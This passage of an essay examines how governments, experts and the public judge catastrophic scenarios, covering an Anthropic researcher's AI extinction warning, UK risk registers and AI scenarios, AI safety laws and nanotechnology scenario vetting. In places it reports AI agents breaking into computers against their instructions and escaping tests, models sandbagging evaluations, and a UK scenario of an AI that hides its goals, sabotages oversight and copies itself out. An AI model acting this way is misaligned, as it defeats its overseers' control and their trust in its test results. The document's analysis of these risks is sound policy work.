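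His description makes the danger look avoidable but does not make it unlikely, because he also says companies are racing to give these agents better tools and more freedom. Lambert is more reassured by the agents' behaviour. He reads the incidents as agents trying hard to complete the tasks people gave them, with skills nobody knew they had. One of his readers replied that investigators had found the agents knew the break-in was out of bounds, and that this rarely stopped them. The reader added that any widely used system will eventually receive a badly specified or malicious instruction. This seems a strong reply to Lambert's point about obedience, though a computer break-in is still very far from killing everyone.

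Coxon and his colleagues said little about how AI would get from one to the other. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who supports AI regulation, complains about this in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), and uses a standard formula to show what was missing:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is what people could lose, and vulnerability is the fraction of that the event would destroy. If there is a 20% chance that someone uses AI to create a pandemic that would kill 5% of the world's 8 billion people, the expected loss is 0.20 × 8 billion × 0.05, or 80 million lives. A 1% chance of extinction gives the same expected loss, yet a person could accept the pandemic estimate and still consider extinction absurd.

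Benthall thinks the warnings left all three terms vague. "AI" is not a specific hazard, and Marks's phrase "or similarly bad outcomes" leaves unclear what people stand to lose. Vulnerability to an engineered virus is a question for virologists, not for people who build language models. He adds that if such a virus is feasible, someone may eventually make it without AI, so governments should invest in public health regardless of what happens with AI. That is good advice, but AI would still add to the danger if it made the virus available sooner or to more people.

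The formula also helps sort the other objections. Newport's mostly concern the hazard, since he wants to know which systems are dangerous and why anyone builds them. Marcus objects mainly on vulnerability. He says that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to kill everyone, someone would still have to explain how it could, and he has never seen a convincing account. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, but he takes biological risks and attacks on infrastructure seriously. Like the sceptics in the 2023 debates, Marcus and Lambert reject total extinction but not disasters that many people would survive.

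Axios' editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Seeing unreleased models gives insiders better evidence about what AI will soon be able to do, but much less evidence about how well humanity would resist. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what competition would lead it to do later.

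### Why this warning spread

Researchers had issued similar warnings before. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not stop. Geudens (2026) recalls in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

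Several researchers then resigned over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing more vaguely in a letter that the world was in peril. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government in a signed letter to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

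*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) finds that neither the July letter nor any of the resignations drew such a quick response from both parties. The table shows these warnings alongside three conditions people have used to explain the difference.

| Warning | Views on X | Majority against data centres | AI break-ins in the news | Senior insiders agreed publicly |
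|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | – | No | No | Yes |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | Just forming | No | No |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lichtenberg's main explanation is the backlash against data centres. Pollsters first found majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry may have been more willing to believe that it was dangerous.

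Coxon told WIRED that it was "basically a question of timing", because AI systems had recently escaped from tests. His explanation fits the resignations of Leike and Sharma, which came before those incidents. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the incidents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had since dried the ground.

According to paddo, the warning mattered because Anthropic's own staff confirmed it, whereas companies had stayed silent about earlier resignations. Hubinger replied early enough for this explanation to be possible. But in 2023 the heads of three leading companies had publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, so insiders' agreement can't explain the reception by itself.

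The July letter is a problem for all three explanations, because it appeared after the turn against data centres and the first reports of escaped models, and had far more signatories than Coxon had supporters at Anthropic. The most obvious differences are in the message. The July signatories asked for tools to control the pace of development, while Coxon and Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger gave a number and a date. More had also come out about the incidents by September, including an August investigation that found them worse than the first announcements implied.

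Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for The Wall Street Journal, thought the warning drew wide attention partly because Coxon was leaving the industry and had nothing left to gain. But Leike and Sharma had also resigned, and Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported on the shares he gave up. Giving up the shares may have kept the story going, but it probably didn't make the post spread.

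Early publicity helped Coxon's post. The Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Lambert considers this normal practice and believes nobody involved expected such a response. The post got 28 times as many views as Leike's, which is more than ordinary press coordination can explain.

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it, whether or not it is true. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once others have done so. Both could have happened, with Anthropic's researchers revealing old beliefs while strangers picked up new ones. Outsiders could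 learn about opinion inside the companies from a preference cascade, but an availability cascade would give them no evidence. The size of the audience therefore doesn't make Coxon's claim any more credible than Sharma's.

The 169 million views also overstate how many people the warning reached or persuaded. X counts repeat views by the same person, and about one view in 210 led to a like.

One episode can't show which of these causes mattered most, because nearly all of them were present at once. After a post has spread, people can also easily find reasons why it had to. Comparing many warnings that differed in only one respect would give better evidence, but even that could miss the role of luck in whose post influential people happen to share first.

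### What followed by December

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

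It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused, even though the accord came three weeks after the warning. Sanders was drafting his bill before the resignation, and Amodei had called for faster AI policy in June. The July letter and the summer's incidents had also put pressure on the companies and the government.

The September Quinnipiac poll found most Americans worried about human survival, but a single poll can't show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind. Measuring that would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after September 8.

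Anthropic's listing went ahead in November, despite Sacks's demand. The same month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic had already let in the first outside evaluators.

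Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities might be necessary. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can make it safe. Both take the danger seriously, but they disagree mostly about whether competing companies can manage it while continuing to build AI.

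## How governments decide which scenarios to plan for

In February 2026, seven months before Coxon resigned, a member of Parliament asked whether Britain's next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already treated AI as a "chronic risk" and that a separate AI risk register in the science and technology department included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include them.

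Government officials generally assign contested scenarios to categories, each with its own rule for what it includes. They rarely announce that a scenario is plausible or far-fetched.

### The reasonable worst case

The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the UK government's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, according to its introductory page. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from floods to an attack on a NATO ally.

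To identify risks, UK officials consult experts inside and outside government about what could go wrong. Each risk then gets an owner, usually a department, which has to assess it, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. The owner describes a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under guidance in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's exhibits (2024), this scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Using a worst case for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

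Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessments. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which the UK government published with the register, explains the two scores:

- **Likelihood** runs from 1 to 5. The bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.
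- **Impact** also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, determine the score.

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, assuming that up to half the population falls ill.

Officials thus judge whether a scenario is plausible before they estimate its probability, the same order as in Nordmann's series of terms. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) also discounts implausible variations of a hazard before scoring the rest. But the register's plausibility test is partly about probability, since it removes "highly unlikely" extremes, and the guide gives no figure for the cut-off. If officials remove a scenario at this stage, they never give it a score showing how unlikely they thought it was.

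#### Scoring an AI catastrophe

The LEAP panel's forecasts can be used to place an AI catastrophe on the scale. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe would score 5 for impact. Since the forecasts cover close to five years, its likelihood would score 1 in the slow case and fall on the border between 2 and 3 in the rapid one.

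The likelihood score would also depend on whether officials count a rogue AI system as malicious, because they assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A danger with a 2% chance of occurring over five years has about a 0.8% chance over two, if the chance is the same every year. Calling it malicious would therefore lower its score from 3 to 2. The rule makes sense for terrorists and storms, but a misaligned AI system is not obviously like either.

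The scale is very coarse at its extremes. Human extinction would score 5 for impact, the same as a national power cut, and a one-in-a-billion chance scores 1 for likelihood, the same as one in a thousand. This is reasonable for emergency planners, who could not respond after an extinction. But it means the register can't reflect Roache's argument that an unlikely outcome deserves preparation if it is bad enough, because extra severity beyond a certain point does not raise the score.

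#### Reasonable to whom?

Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, a trade press article, objects that the method is subjective and open to government bias, since someone has to decide what is reasonable. It gives the example of the 2020 influenza scenario, which it says officials chose based on what the health service could reasonably plan for. The pandemic that came was not influenza, and the register now uses a generic pandemic scenario.

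If that account is right, officials confused how bad a pandemic could plausibly be with how bad a pandemic the country could afford to prepare for. The same could easily happen with AI, because a department that has no idea what it would do about an AI takeover has a motive to judge the scenario unreasonable.

The demand for data or precedent is another obstacle. A scenario about an unknown pathogen meets this demand because there have been many pandemics, but there has never been an AI takeover. The Hugging Face break-in is a precedent for AI agents attacking computers, so it could support a worst-case scenario about a rogue cyberattack, but it is little help in describing anything much larger.

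### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The 2026 guide classes it as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks weaken the economy, security or way of life over years, while acute risks are sudden events that need an emergency response.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks without scoring their likelihood. It explains that they are too systemic and lasting for the usual probabilistic method to work well. Each entry instead describes the current evidence, some vulnerabilities and how the risk might develop.

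The entry on AI mentions biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images, lost jobs, cyberattacks, an arms race and the design of biological weapons. It does not mention loss of control, although the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has warned that humans might one day lose control of autonomous AI, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

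The chronic category suits the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence over many years, but not a sudden takeover, which would be an acute event. The 2026 guide partly addresses this by requiring the owners of acute risks to show how AI could make those risks worse. AI can, for instance, speed up cyberattacks and enable less skilled attackers to carry them out. That example covers misuse by people, not an AI system acting against everyone's wishes.

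The public register doesn't list everything the government takes seriously. It leaves out some highly sensitive matters, and Jarvis's answer shows that another department has loss-of-control scenarios on its own list.

### Scenarios for testing policy

In 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote five scenarios about AI in 2030 so that officials could try out policies on them. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) calls them plausible in the sense that the experts it consulted "generally felt these scenarios could happen". This is a much weaker test than the register's, since it requires neither precedent nor data.

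More than 70 experts contributed. They started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The office defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible combinations.

To narrow down the 32 combinations, the team compared each outcome with every other and looked for pairs that were incoherent or particularly implausible. Ruling out a single pair, such as very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, would remove 8 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. A few such judgments can therefore eliminate most of the combinations. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the final five, one of which came close to the pair used as an example here.

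They voted for diverse and interesting scenarios rather than the most plausible ones. The office also left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own ideas, though it calls it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. Every scenario therefore includes a premise its makers didn't believe. This is a legitimate use of a thought experiment, as Nordmann would allow, but quoting one of these scenarios as an official forecast would be a mistake.

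#### Asking the public

The office also commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public in three places, an unusual step that is close to what Urueña recommends. Participants found the scenario with powerful, unpredictable and freely available AI largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting. They regarded mass disruption of jobs as inevitable. They were divided over "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become too capable for anyone to test fully. Some considered it quite plausible given the pace of development.

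Participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The availability effect from the psychological experiments may explain this, but so could the scenarios, which were deliberately gloomy. The workshops had 32 participants, so they can show what reasons people give but not how common any view is.

#### The 2026 update

Plausibility judgments about AI go out of date quickly. In 2023, the low end of the range for AI capability in 2030 was a system that only responds to requests under human oversight. AI agents have already passed that level, so half of the original 32 scenario combinations are no longer possible.

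The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, raised the limits of AI capability in its scenarios. The new lower limit is AI that supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. Three months later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so even this limit may be too low.

The update also goes much further on loss of control. In October 2023, a UK government paper on the future risks of AI concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, although many experts considered one highly unlikely. Such a threat would require AI systems to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

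Most of this happens in "Take-Off", one of the five scenarios of 2026. The leading AI system develops a goal of resisting human control during training, without its developers noticing. An arms race with China leads people to dismiss the warning signs and put the system in charge of critical infrastructure. The system sabotages work that could limit its freedom, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server.

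The office declined to estimate how likely any of the scenarios is. There are five because the set had to be manageable, so having one takeover scenario among them doesn't imply a 20% chance of a takeover. Including "Take-Off" shows that British officials consider a takeover worth testing policies against, but not that they expect one or that anyone has a plan for it.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

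The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

According to a summary of the report's findings, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as telling a test from real use. They report that experts are divided on how likely a future loss of control is, as described at the start, and leave governments to decide what to do about it.

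The finding about current systems dates from February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more, and the Hugging Face break-in also happened after the report. An official who relies on the February finding today is therefore using a description of weaker systems.

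Bengio and colleagues treat gradual scenarios separately and more sceptically, in a section on human autonomy. If people lose the skill of making decisions, they may become worse at overseeing AI, and many such small losses could add up to a large effect on society. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that nobody has a method for measuring them. They therefore accept the sudden scenario as an emerging risk more readily than the gradual one, while Britain's register, which classes AI as a chronic risk, is better suited to the gradual one.

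#### Acting on thin evidence

The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence, is harder because that evidence may not arrive in time. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for this. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In experiments, some models have performed worse on purpose, so a reassuring test result may be misleading. Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong, but keep much of this private.

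Companies have already had to decide which scenarios to plan for. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They took a precaution because they could not rule out a danger, which is the reasoning Nordmann objected to in Bostrom. That reasoning is more defensible here because the companies had tested for a specific ability and could add safeguards without giving up the product.

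One way to handle the dilemma is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises to take certain measures if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Nordmann complained of arguments that begin with an "if" and then treat the possibility as fact, whereas an if-then commitment requires action only once the condition is met. Someone who finds the scenario far-fetched can still sign up, expecting never to have to act. However, the commitment relies on tests to detect the ability, so a model that hides its abilities wouldn't trigger the measures.

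### What the law counts as catastrophic

Some governments have turned such promises into legal duties, and a law has to define what it covers. Two texts from 2025 name loss of control directly: California's SB 53, signed that September, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table gives the terms on which each was adopted.

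| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Loss of control | A model evades the control of its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
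| Harm required | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No fixed number; a significant impact that can spread widely |
| Evidence from developers | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, reports of serious incidents | Risk scenarios, model evaluations, estimates of probability and severity, a report to the EU's AI Office |

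SB 53 also covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, or that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The EU code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

People can support either text without believing that AI could cause human extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as having more than 50 victims, while the LEAP panel's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. The panel's median expert thought an AI disaster of roughly the size in SB 53 was more likely than not by 2050. Legislators who dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction can still vote for a law with such a low threshold, and its reporting duties would also produce evidence about the larger danger.

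Both definitions fit the gradual scenario poorly. Losing influence over an economy is not a "single incident", and it could happen while every AI model does exactly what its owner wants. The EU's wording is broader because it has no threshold for deaths or damage, but it still concerns control over a model, not over a society.

The legal counterpart of plausibility is foreseeability. SB 53 applies to risks that are "foreseeable and material", and the AI Act refers to effects that are "reasonably foreseeable". In practice, the developer is the first to judge which risks qualify. It writes the framework, sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and runs most of the tests. This is convenient because developers have the information, but it leaves a contested judgment to the party with the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. The EU code provides some protection by usually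 requiring developers to bring in independent evaluators as well.

### Does naming a scenario crowd out present harms?

Many experts told the Government Office for Science in 2023 that existential risks were very unlikely and had few plausible routes, and that officials should concentrate on harms AI already causes. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that existential risks did not distract newspaper readers from present harms, but planning for those risks could still leave less room for present harms in government, where documents have limited space and staff have limited time.

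The International AI Safety Report, for example, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in its 2025 edition. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to focus on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues explain that other bodies, including the UN's panel, address the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work and officials read it alongside the report, but otherwise the critics have a point, at least about this report.

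The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers bias, fraud and jobs in its entry on AI but leaves out loss of control, so speculative dangers don't always push out present ones. The two also don't always compete, because independent testing and incident reports would help with a biased model as well as a deceptive one.

People who want loss of control on the list reply that leaving it out is also a judgment. A risk that is missing from a register has no owner, no score and nobody assigned to notice when the evidence changes. The influenza scenario shows the harm this can do. But some omissions are right, such as leaving out an alien invasion, so the reply is a reason to explain omissions rather than to include every scenario. Officials could publish a short list of scenarios they considered and rejected, with the reason for each rejection and the evidence that would reverse it. For AI, that evidence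 might be an agent that copies itself and resists shutdown outside a test.

Britain also has a partial safeguard in case it leaves an important scenario out of its planning. It prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as power cuts and mass illness. Backup generators work just as well if an AI system caused the blackout. But this kind of planning assumes that nothing is actively obstructing the recovery, for example by trying to stop engineers from restoring the grid. That assumption fails in an AI takeover, the scenario that worries people most, so general preparedness would be least useful there.

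## Scenario vetting in nanotechnology

When British officials wrote their AI scenarios in 2023, they relied largely on experts' feeling that the scenarios could happen. Fifteen years earlier, social scientists in Arizona had tried a stricter procedure, called vetting, on nanotechnology scenarios. Before anyone else discussed an imagined device, specialists looked for technical reasons why it would fail. The social scientists wanted to counter wild speculation about nanotechnology, including a long dispute over a machine that might consume all life on Earth.

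### The grey goo dispute

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described an "assembler", a machine smaller than most living cells that would build objects by placing molecules one after another. Since it could build almost anything, it could also build a copy of itself. Drexler supposed that an assembler might contain a billion atoms and place a million of them a second. It would then finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and both machines would start on further copies.

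If the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, it grows very quickly:

- After 36 doublings, or ten hours, there are 2³⁶ machines, which is about 69 billion.
- A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so the machines together weigh a tonne after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours.
- They outweigh the Earth after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

Drexler pointed out that the machines would run out of raw materials long before that. He worried about a hardier replicator that could feed on living things, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

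Drexler was also nanotechnology's best-known enthusiast. He founded the Foresight Institute to promote the technology's benefits and help avoid its dangers, and the institute later described its mission as covering AI and biotechnology too. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey (2004) observes that the controversy over Drexler's vision was more about whether anyone could make the machines he envisioned in large numbers than whether they would be desirable.

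Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider public in an essay for *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics, in which he included AI more intelligent than people, mainly because all three could produce things that copy themselves. The harm from a single mistake or attack could therefore multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

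#### The technical arguments

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could not work. He set out his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001 and debated them with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

Smalley argued that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they were moving would stick to them. Drexler replied that assemblers needed no such fingers because they would hold reactive molecules in position and bring them together. He noted that living cells already contain machinery that builds proteins from instructions. Smalley answered that this machinery depends on water and could never make steel or a computer chip. He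 added that outside a cell, pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

These were technical arguments that experiments could in principle have settled, but Drexler had no working assembler and Smalley had not proved that every possible design would fail.

#### The arguments about reputation

Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children, having read school essays in which pupils worried about self-copying machines. The complaint may have been fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the machines could work.

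American officials had their own reasons to avoid assemblers. Toumey describes how the government's nanotechnology programme distanced itself from them, which protected it from the accusation of spending taxes on fantasies. Yet an official booklet listed invisible aircraft and computers millions of times faster than the supercomputers of the day as things people might expect. The government was mostly interested in products that companies could sell fairly soon, but it clearly tolerated some extravagant predictions.

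Many researchers also had a stake in the field's reputation. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) describe how "nano" began to spread through the titles of papers and grant proposals in the early 1990s, partly because scientists relabelled existing work to attract money. A chemist who had never thought about assemblers could therefore lose funding if the public associated nanotechnology with grey goo.

In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report for the British government. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying machines were possible and no interest among mainstream scientists in developing them. They considered the prospect too remote to concern regulators and recommended research on whether tiny particles already in use might be toxic.

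This order of priorities was sensible, but a lack of published evidence is a weak reason to call something impossible when funders and researchers have been avoiding the subject. Drexler had by then played down the accident he had made famous. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could use assemblers without ever building one that could survive on its own, so someone would have to make grey goo deliberately.

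The dispute over grey goo made the scenario disreputable without settling whether it was possible. In the twenty years after Drexler's book, nobody built a general-purpose assembler or showed that physics forbids one. A US National Research Council committee examined the question at Congress's request. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and it recommended experiments.

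### The history of anticipatory governance

In 2003, Congress passed a law that funded nanotechnology research and called for social scientists to work alongside the laboratories. According to *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008), research on the ethical, legal and social issues of nanotechnology barely existed before then, but five years later it had a journal and a professional society.

The US National Science Foundation funded the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), which developed anticipatory governance, the approach that Urueña later defended against Nordmann. Selin (2011), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, cites a 2008 definition of the approach, in which people work together to imagine and criticise the issues a new technology raises, and so influence them. In slides from Arizona State University, the centre's director, David Guston, describes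 it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

The hurry comes from a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't know what a technology will do to society until it is widely used, but by then markets, habits and laws have grown up around it and it is hard to change. The design of the car, for example, was easiest to influence before anyone had seen the traffic jams cars would cause.

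Acting early means discussing things that don't exist yet, and Selin found that people tended to end such discussions by calling future applications "impossible". NanoFutures, the centre's scenario project, vetted its devices first so that nobody could dismiss discussion of their social effects on technical grounds.

### How NanoFutures worked

The team collected ideas from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and wrote up ten of them as "scenes", short descriptions of future products in the style of technical sales literature. One described a brain chip that received information overnight, so that its owner woke up knowing it. The scenes covered enhancements of the human body and related technologies, some of them close to existing research and others decades away.

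Conventional scenarios have plots involving governments, companies and social movements. The team deliberately left these out so that readers would raise their own concerns and not just react to the team's. Selin acknowledges that presenting the future as a set of products has the drawback of encouraging people to think like consumers.

#### Asking the specialists

Scientists and engineers at the university then met to discuss whether each device in the scenes was possible on current understanding, whether there was a better way to do the same thing, and what changes would make the description more plausible.

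The scientists often began by saying that nobody was doing such work. The facilitator then asked whether the device would work if researchers overcame one particular obstacle. By repeating this question, the group listed the discoveries the device would need. The specialists therefore had to state every condition, whereas Nordmann had complained that arguments about future technology tend to leave the conditions out.

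Most scenes needed only small changes. A senior scientist and his laboratory quickly approved a system for identifying people from DNA in sewage. The brain chip became a network of chips because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain handles memory. This change made the scene less dependent on that unanswered question, but specialists who repair scenes as well as test them may keep devices they should have rejected.

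#### Searching the literature and drawing roadmaps

The specialists also suggested search terms, such as "neuron chip". Colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used these terms to search 4,700 publications and listed the leading papers, authors, institutions and countries. Selin treats continuing research as a further sign that a device could be plausible.

A search of this kind is much weaker evidence than a calculation, because papers show that people are working on a problem, not that they will solve it. Scientists also published many papers on cold fusion, one of the cases Toumey compares with nanotechnology, without producing a usable source of energy.

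Finally, the groups drew roadmaps. They worked backwards from the finished product to current research, listed the obstacles in between and estimated when researchers might overcome each one. A roadmap makes disagreements easier to find, since two people who both call a device plausible may expect different obstacles and dates. Drawing a roadmap sometimes also led a group to a neater design.

### The magnetic tattoo

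One of the original ten scenes described a tattoo that its owner could redesign. A tattooist would inject magnetic ink under the skin, and small electromagnets would move the ink into a new pattern.

An engineer at the university's Center for Solid State Sciences explained why this would fail. The scene needed the ink to move sideways, but a magnet pulls a particle towards itself, so a magnet strong enough to move the ink would pull it straight out of the skin. He supported this with equations for how particles move in magnetic fields of different strengths.

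He then looked for a version that would work, and realised the fault could be useful. If a tattooist injected the ink in a fixed design, a magnet could later remove all of it. The calculations supported this removable tattoo, and the group judged it plausible. The team dropped the adjustable tattoo, and neither version is among the six scenes it published.

Vetting worked well here because the scene's claim was specific and the relevant physics was already known. The designers had no reason to dispute the calculation. Smalley and Drexler, by contrast, were both specialists and disagreed about the chemistry itself, so a workshop between them would probably have ended in disagreement, as their letters did.

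Nobody built the removable tattoo or tried it on a person, so calling it plausible meant only that it agreed with known physics. Researchers had yet to find out whether it would hurt or leave particles behind.

### Who did the vetting

Scientists were hard to recruit. The team sent a mass mailing to people with relevant expertise and delivered scenes by hand. It then invited people to a focus group instead, which produced one session. Later sessions depended on personal contacts, and most of those who came already knew the centre or had worked with science policy.

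This matters because scientists who thought the scenes were silly had little reason to attend. Those who did attend were probably more sympathetic to the project than their colleagues, and all of them worked at one university. Selin doesn't claim the process was comprehensive. She compares it with the usual alternative, in which one scientist predicts what more funding for his own field will do for society, and NanoFutures was surely better than that.

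### What the website produced

The NanoFutures website opened in May 2008. Visitors could comment on the six scenes, rewrite them or add their own. An invitation on the Foresight Institute's blog, *Nanodot readers invited to create/edit nano-scenarios*, explained that scientists had already assessed technical plausibility. Readers were to judge whether the scenes were socially, economically and politically plausible, and whether they were desirable.

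According to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009*, the team sent 846 targeted emails to nanotechnology researchers and approached organisations that may have had thousands of members. By July 2008 it had received 78 comments, an average of 13 per scene. The centre called this "obviously disappointing" because it had hoped to start a conversation that would keep itself going.

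The comments were still fairly thoughtful. The table describes the six devices and gives an example of what people wrote about each.

| Scene | Device | Concern or idea in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered tissues | A printer that builds organs from living cells | The same method could produce meat |
| Brain chip | Implants that feed information to the brain | Someone could hack them, as people have hacked pacemakers |
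| Sewer surveillance | Fast DNA analysis of waste water | The authorities could track criminals or illegal immigrants |
| Disease detector | A monitor that finds illness before symptoms appear | Poor people would not get it, and others would have needless treatment |
| Barless prison | An injected drug that a radio signal activates if prisoners leave a set area | Existing prisons are too corrupt to use it well |
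| Bionic eyes | Artificial eyes with zoom and night vision | Nobody may be monitoring how they interact with other implants |

Most people reasoned from existing technologies and institutions, and few relied on science fiction. They also disagreed about when to debate the ethics. One person wanted researchers to prove first that a device works, and another replied that the ethical questions had to come first. Their disagreement is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but the technology is hard to change by the time those effects are known.

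Another aim of the project was to learn how different communities judge plausibility. In an early version of her paper, Selin expected scientists, activists and members of the public to have different standards, but had no data yet. In the published version, she refers readers to Selin and Hudson, who examine in *Envisioning nanotechnology* how far the website led to genuine dialogue. The only hint about plausibility in the centre's report is that some scenes prompted more words of doubt, such as "really" and "probably", than others. With so few comments, any comparison between communities would have been weak.

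### A second attempt, with surveys

For its next round, on energy, the team looked for vetters outside its own circle. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0531194* describes how staff chose keywords for each scene, Georgia Tech used them to find researchers with recent papers, and the team invited several hundred of these researchers to fill in an online survey about the scene closest to their work.

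Better targeting did not solve the recruitment problem. Between one and 26 people answered each survey, so in the worst case a single volunteer provided the outside check. When the answers were few or conflicting, the team went back to researchers at its own university.

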